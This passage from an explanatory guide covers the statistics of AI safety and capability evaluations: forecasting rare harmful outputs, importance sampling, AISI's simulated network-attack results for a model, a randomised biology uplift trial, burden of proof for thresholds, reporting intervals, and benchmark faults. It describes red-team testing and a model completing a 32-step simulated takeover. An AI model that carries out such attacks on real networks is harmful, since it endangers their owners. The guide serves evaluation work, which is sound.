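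To validate the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances and tested four Anthropic models. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model without sampling responses. Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

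These results are encouraging, but large errors remain. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 log scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten typically missed by a factor of 3,000 or more. The line depends on only ten requests, and the method doesn't provide an interval. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Such a forecast is useful for deciding what to investigate further, but it shouldn't be the main evidence that a catastrophic failure won't happen.

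Estimating each request's probability of producing a harmful response by ordinary sampling takes many responses. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with *importance sampling*. They drew responses from an altered model that fails more often, then weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful response is 200 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as 1/200 of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be of little use for predicting the probability for another.

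### One success shows that it can happen

Showing that a system *can* do something dangerous takes much less evidence than showing how often it does. One success is enough to show that it can, if the evaluator has checked that it is genuine and described the conditions.

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. One completion would have been enough to show that the model could take over this network without human help. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing the attack does not show that the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

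In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. This was double the first version's success rate, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance. The Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the second. *Fisher's exact test*, which compares two shares from separate small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the evaluator would need more than 40 attempts with each version for 80% power.

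The newer version probably is better. Apart from the difference between three successes and six, it also completed a second network that the earlier one had failed to complete. AISI's average number of completed steps is also more informative than the count of full successes. The first version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

Failures establish less, since a system that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, by the formula for a clean record. And if an expert fails to make a system misbehave, we need to know how often the same effort would succeed on a system known to be unsafe. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failed effort divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of safe ones, a failed effort divides the odds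 by only 1.5. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends measuring the success rate on unsafe systems by using a reference model with the dangerous capability, and notes that developers rarely report this rate.

### A biology trial with no significant difference

Some safety tests have human subjects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

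The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the group with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the other group (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

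The trial had too few successes to give a more precise estimate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, which would have given about 90% power with 75 people per group. The tasks proved much harder than expected. The researchers would have needed about 320 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power in a two-sided test.

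The researchers then used a Bayesian mixed model to combine the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. This estimate is more informative than the main result because it uses more successes, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also measures success on single tasks, not completion of the whole sequence.

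The group with language models also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This suggests that the models helped people make progress, although the 21 results aren't independent evidence because the steps involve the same people.

The paper's summary says that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. "We did not observe an increase" would be more accurate, because the interval for the main outcome includes a large increase. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, for beginners using those models. It doesn't show the effect of late-2026 models or of models used by experts, and Hong and colleagues warn against using its result as a worst-case estimate.

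### Who has to prove what

Safety policies often include a threshold, such as a failure rate of 1%, above which a developer must hold back a system or add safeguards. Comparing an uncertain result with the threshold requires deciding who bears the burden of proof. A developer who must show that the failure rate is below 1% needs an upper bound on the rate that is below 1%, while a critic who must show that it is above 1% needs a lower bound above 1%.

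With 300 trials and one-sided 95% bounds, the developer can prove their claim only if there are no failures, and the critic can prove theirs only if there are at least seven. Any result from one to six failures proves neither claim, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The biology trial was also inconclusive. It didn't show that language models help beginners, but it didn't rule out that they double the success rate. A policy should specify in advance what follows an inconclusive result, such as a larger test or a restricted release.

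A test that allows no failures in 300 trials also rejects some safe systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.3% would fail at least once 59% of the time, and its developer would have to hold it back. Running 773 trials and allowing up to three failures keeps the risk of passing a system with a 1% failure rate at about 5%, but rejects the 0.3% system only about 20% of the time. Developers of safe systems therefore benefit from extra trials, which is a reason to make them pay for the testing.

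The choice of formula can matter even more. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification method for regulators based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that works for any score between fixed limits. The paper acknowledges that the method may force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. This extra strictness is unnecessary for right-or-wrong results, which have an exact formula. After 300 trials without a failure, the standard Hoeffding upper bound on the failure rate is 7.1%, compared with 0.99% from the exact formula. Ruling out a 1% failure rate would take almost 15,000 clean trials with Hoeffding instead of 299.

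The usual 5% error rate is a convention, and a test for rude replies shouldn't use the same rate as a test for help with biological weapons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how to derive the standard of evidence from the harm each error would do. Suppose releasing an unsafe system would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one. Release then makes sense only if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to 100.

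If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, each trial without a failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.99/0.995. Starting from even odds, it takes 915 such trials to reach 1 to 100. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204. People will disagree about the starting odds and about how much worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to reject a safe one, so whoever sets the threshold should publish both assumptions. For the rarest and most serious harms, it may be impractical to run enough trials. The decision then has to rest on other grounds, such as tests of the safeguards or limits on who can use the system.

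## Writing the results section and checking someone else's

A regulator applying a failure threshold, or a company choosing between systems A and B, often sees only the results section of someone else's report. Readers can redo most of the calculations behind the results if that section gives the counts, but none of them if it gives only a percentage and a verdict.

### The order of a results section

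A results section is easiest to check in this order:

1. the claim, in one sentence, with the versions of the systems it covers;
2. the metric, and whether it estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy;
3. the counts of items, trials per item, clusters, refusals and lost trials;
4. each score with its interval, the interval's level and the method;
5. the comparison, as a gap with its own interval, and the number of comparisons made;
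6. the breakdowns that the evaluator planned before seeing any results;
7. anything the evaluator noticed afterwards, labelled as exploratory;
8. the limits, meaning the items, users and conditions that the claim leaves out.

The claim comes first because the right metric and interval depend on it. It should be no broader than what the test measures. NIST notes that people often claim a capability such as mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measures only accuracy at answering mathematics problems.

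Here is a specimen for the invented data.

> System B answered more questions correctly than System A, but the evidence that B is better at questions of this kind in general is weak. Each system answered the same 200 questions once, with a single prompt wording, and we marked each answer right or wrong against an answer key. B got 162 right (81.0%) and A got 150 (75.0%). Only one system was right on 36 questions, B on 24 and A on 12. We estimate that B's accuracy on questions of this kind in general is 6.0 points higher than A's (95% interval 0.2 to 11.8, paired normal method; McNemar mid-p = 0.047). This was the only comparison between systems. In a planned breakdown by language, B was ahead in English and Spanish and A was ahead in Swahili and Yoruba, but a test of whether the lead varies by language was inconclusive (p = 0.06). In an exploratory analysis, B's lead was 27 points larger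 in English and Spanish together than in Swahili and Yoruba together. We chose this grouping after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new questions. There were only ten Yoruba questions, which is too few for any claim about Yoruba.

| Items | A right | B right | Only A | Only B | B's lead, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 150 (68.6 to 80.5) | 162 (75.0 to 85.8) | 12 | 24 | +6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
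| English, 120 | 96 | 108 | 3 | 15 | +10.0 (3.3 to 16.7) |
| Spanish, 50 | 36 | 41 | 2 | 7 | +10.0 (−1.4 to 21.4) |
| Swahili, 20 | 13 | 10 | 4 | 1 | −15.0 (too few items) |
| Yoruba, 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −20.0 (too few items) |

*Invented data: right answers, with 95% Wilson intervals in percent for the overall scores, and leads in percentage points.*

A reader can recalculate every figure in the paragraph from this table. The last two rows have no interval because the normal method is unreliable when only four or five items separate the systems. If there is room for only one line, it should be "B leads by 6 points on 200 items (95% interval 0.2 to 11.8)".

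### What an error bar shows

Many charts have unlabelled error bars. A bar that extends one standard error either side of the score covers the true value about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide. If the bars extend one standard error either side, A's ends at 78.1% and B's begins at 78.2%, so B looks like the clear winner. If they show 95% normal intervals, they overlap by more than five points and the systems look tied.

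Checking whether error bars overlap is not a proper test of the difference between two scores, even when the scores are independent. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the gap is 2/√2 = 1.41 standard errors of the difference, which gives a p-value of 0.16. If their 95% bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.006.

Under NIST Technical Note 1297, anyone who reports an expanded uncertainty for a measurement must also give the coverage factor, which is the number of standard errors it spans. Following this rule would prevent the confusion. For right-or-wrong scores with one trial per item, a reader can sometimes work out what an unlabelled bar means by comparing it with the simple standard error. For a score of 75% on 200 items, a bar that extends about 3 points either side shows one standard error, and a bar that extends about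 6 points shows a 95% interval.

Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, describes how several organisations report uncertainty. His examples are charts he came across, not a systematic count, but they show how much practice varies. Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system with standard errors. Scale AI, which runs public rankings, printed a plus-or-minus figure that its full leaderboard called only a "range". Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of an interactive chart. The only 95% intervals he found were METR's, which were clearly labelled but almost too faint to see.

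Anthropic's label was "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo objects that readers can't tell whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what level. "Within problems" may also mean that Anthropic resampled the trials for each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars show only the uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark, and could be far too short for a claim about mathematics or coding in general.

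Arawjo recommends 95% intervals as the default but doubts that ordinary error bars are the best way to draw them. He cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), in which people misread error bars on bar charts. They judged values inside the coloured bar to be more likely than values above it, and they treated every value within the error bar as possible and every value outside it as impossible. People drew more accurate conclusions from *gradient plots*, which show the 95% interval as a solid block that fades out at both ends. Violin plots, whose width shows how plausible each value is, worked equally well.

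The original gradient relies on a t-distribution, which Arawjo considers unsuitable for most evaluations. His objection is too strong when there are a few hundred independent items and the score is well away from 0% and 100%, but his version works with any kind of interval. He keeps the 95% interval solid, then fades the colour to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. For A, using Wilson intervals, the solid part would run from 68.6% to 80.5%, and the colour would fade to 20% opacity at 66.4% and 82.0% and to 2% at 63.8% and 83.6%.

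Graded bars should help people read a single score, but they don't solve the problem of comparing two scores. Arawjo notes that readers who compare 95% bars tend to be too cautious, and suggests that a solid 90% interval might work better. A chart meant to show whether B beats A should instead plot B's lead over A, with one bar from 0.2 to 11.8 and a line at zero.

### What the official guidance asks for

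Much of the official guidance builds on AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft in January 2026. NIST has since published a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. It is open for comments until 22 February 2027.

The AI 800-2 draft has three practices on analysis and reporting, which Princeton University quotes and discusses in its comment. The first, on statistical uncertainty, distinguishes the randomness in a system's answers from the luck in the choice of items, and warns that the analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and test conditions. The second, on sharing, advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a system did, as an emerging practice. The third is to make only qualified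 claims.

The Princeton researchers want the qualifications to specify whether a claim is about a system working alone or with a person checking its work, since 90% accuracy may be enough only when someone is checking. They also want transcripts treated as essential for safety evaluations. They learned from transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores would not have revealed. Both suggestions are good, and the draft's "consider" is also too weak for item-level results. Evaluators already have the table and, as Burnell and colleagues argued, outsiders can check very little without it.

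ISED, Canada's industry department, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a system that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. ISED describes this interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with similar questions, but that range would be wider because the second score has its own sampling error. Only about 83% of repeat scores would fall within the first run's interval.

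ISED then compares scores of 83 and 87 and says that, because their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer the second system. The caution is justified here, although overlap is the wrong test. Even if the second system correctly answered the same 83 questions as the first and four more, the McNemar mid-p value would be 0.06. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

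The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document covers choosing and running automated tests but not interpreting their results, so an evaluator can follow all of it and still publish a safety claim with no uncertainty interval. It also leaves out red teaming, tests of how likely a system is to misbehave, and studies of how much AI helps people.

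### Two proposals for standard cards

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard one-page summary that developers would publish wherever people can get the model. For each benchmark, it gives the ability tested, the metric, the score without worked examples in the prompt, and the score under any other prompting method. It also lists the languages tested, which may be far fewer than the developer says the model supports.

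Their sample card, for the open model OLMo 2, has no intervals or item counts. Its one safety score, 80.6, combines six data sets. Readers can see what the developer tested, but they can't tell whether a two-point difference from another model could be due to chance. Adding the number of items and a 95% interval would take two columns.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built software that gathers existing records into one place. It classifies each score at five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite index, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the metric. These levels show, for example, that a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The software also flags missing settings and disagreements between sources.

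The researchers applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. When a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6%. The records come partly from community contributors, so some of the missing settings may have been published but not copied into the records.

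For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Chance explains some of these differences, especially on small benchmarks. If two evaluators each ran the earlier version of A once on the same 200 items, their scores would differ by more than five points about 4% of the time. With 30 such items, this would happen about 40% of the time. Differences in setup probably explain much of the rest.

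### When to withhold data

ISED favours openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous content, methods of attacking a system, and test items that could end up in training data. In its view, the public should get enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can get more under controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators who withhold a data set should still describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with artificial examples.

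These exceptions rarely justify withholding item-level scores. An evaluator can replace each question with an ID number and publish the question's language, its cluster and every system's score on each trial. Others can then run paired tests, adjust for clusters and check the breakdowns without seeing the questions. For attack tests, the evaluator may also need to remove labels that reveal the technique.

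DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and NIST, has 600 questions about knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale keeps the data private so that models can't have seen it before. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a broader version, in which NIST runs outside models on private data sets. But the public can't check hidden questions for mistakes, so someone independent of the benchmark's developer should inspect them.

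NIST also gave a good example of a qualified claim when it launched this programme. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned people not to read too much into the early results because the first version has only a few data sets and tasks.

### Errors that no interval covers

A confidence interval doesn't cover a mistake or a choice that affects the whole test, and the setup alone can affect a score more than all the sampling error. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a system to the test. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, and the higher one used a harness with features OpenAI designed for managing what the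 system keeps in view. The lower score is the one to compare with other companies' systems on the standard harness, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with software that suits it.

The international network says evaluators should always score answers in the same way for every system, but may vary the prompts and settings to find the best each system can do. A chart that mixes these best-case results with results from identical prompts and settings is misleading even if every bar has a correct interval.

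Faulty items are another source of error. According to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 84%. OpenAI chose the 138 because systems often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. Epoch AI's 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, dealt with errors in 42% of them.

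An evaluator should have experts check a random sample of items, including ones that systems got right, to estimate how common faults are. If they find five faulty items in 50, the Wilson interval for the benchmark's fault rate is 4% to 21%. Checking only the failures can raise a system's score but never lower it, because nobody looks for wrong answers that the key accepts. Faults can distort some metrics more than others. When the Princeton team removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, almost every agent's predictability improved, because the faulty answer keys had made confident, correct agents look overconfident.

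*Contamination* means that a system was trained on the test items, or close copies, so its score partly reflects memory. ISED recommends keeping some items private and comparing scores on the public and private items. Suppose A scored 75% on the 200 public items and 63% on 100 private ones. The gap is 12 points with a standard error of √(3.06² + 4.83²) = 5.7, which gives a p-value of 0.04. But the private items may be harder. If a system trained before the benchmark was published shows the same gap, contamination is probably not the cause.

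A private set of 100 items can reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more, so a small private set can miss serious contamination. ISED argues for withholding a large proportion of the items for a different reason: developers can generate new training data from whatever is public. It does not specify an exact proportion.

### Checking a published result

Most of these checks take a few minutes with a calculator, provided that the report includes the counts.

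| Warning sign | Likely mistake | Calculation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Error bar without a label | Readers take one standard error for a 95% interval | Compare the bar with √(p(1 − p)/n); if they match, double the bar |
| A winner declared from separate error bars | No test of the gap | Paired interval from item-level results, or the unpaired formula from the totals |
| "No significant difference" presented as equality | Low power | Check whether the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within a margin set in advance |
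| One striking result among many benchmarks or groups | Uncorrected multiple comparisons | Multiply the p-value by the number of comparisons made |
| Many runs of a small benchmark, with a tiny error bar | Benchmark accuracy presented as general ability | Average each item's trials, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by √n |
| Many questions per passage or software project | Items treated as independent | Multiply the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) |
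| Different numbers of scored items for each system | Refusals or crashes left out | Recalculate with every refusal counted as a failure |
| "No failures found" | A clean record taken as a zero failure rate | Upper bound of about 3/n |
| Scores from a judge model without human labels | The judge's average error left in | Have people label a random sample, then add the average of (human label − judge's label) |
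| Scores from different harnesses, prompts or index versions | A difference in setup taken for a difference in ability | Run both systems under one setup and compare them item by item |
| The best systems all stuck at a similar score below 100% | Faulty items | Check a random sample and put a Wilson interval around the share of faults |
| High score on an old public benchmark | Contamination | Compare the gap between public and private items with the same gap for an older system |
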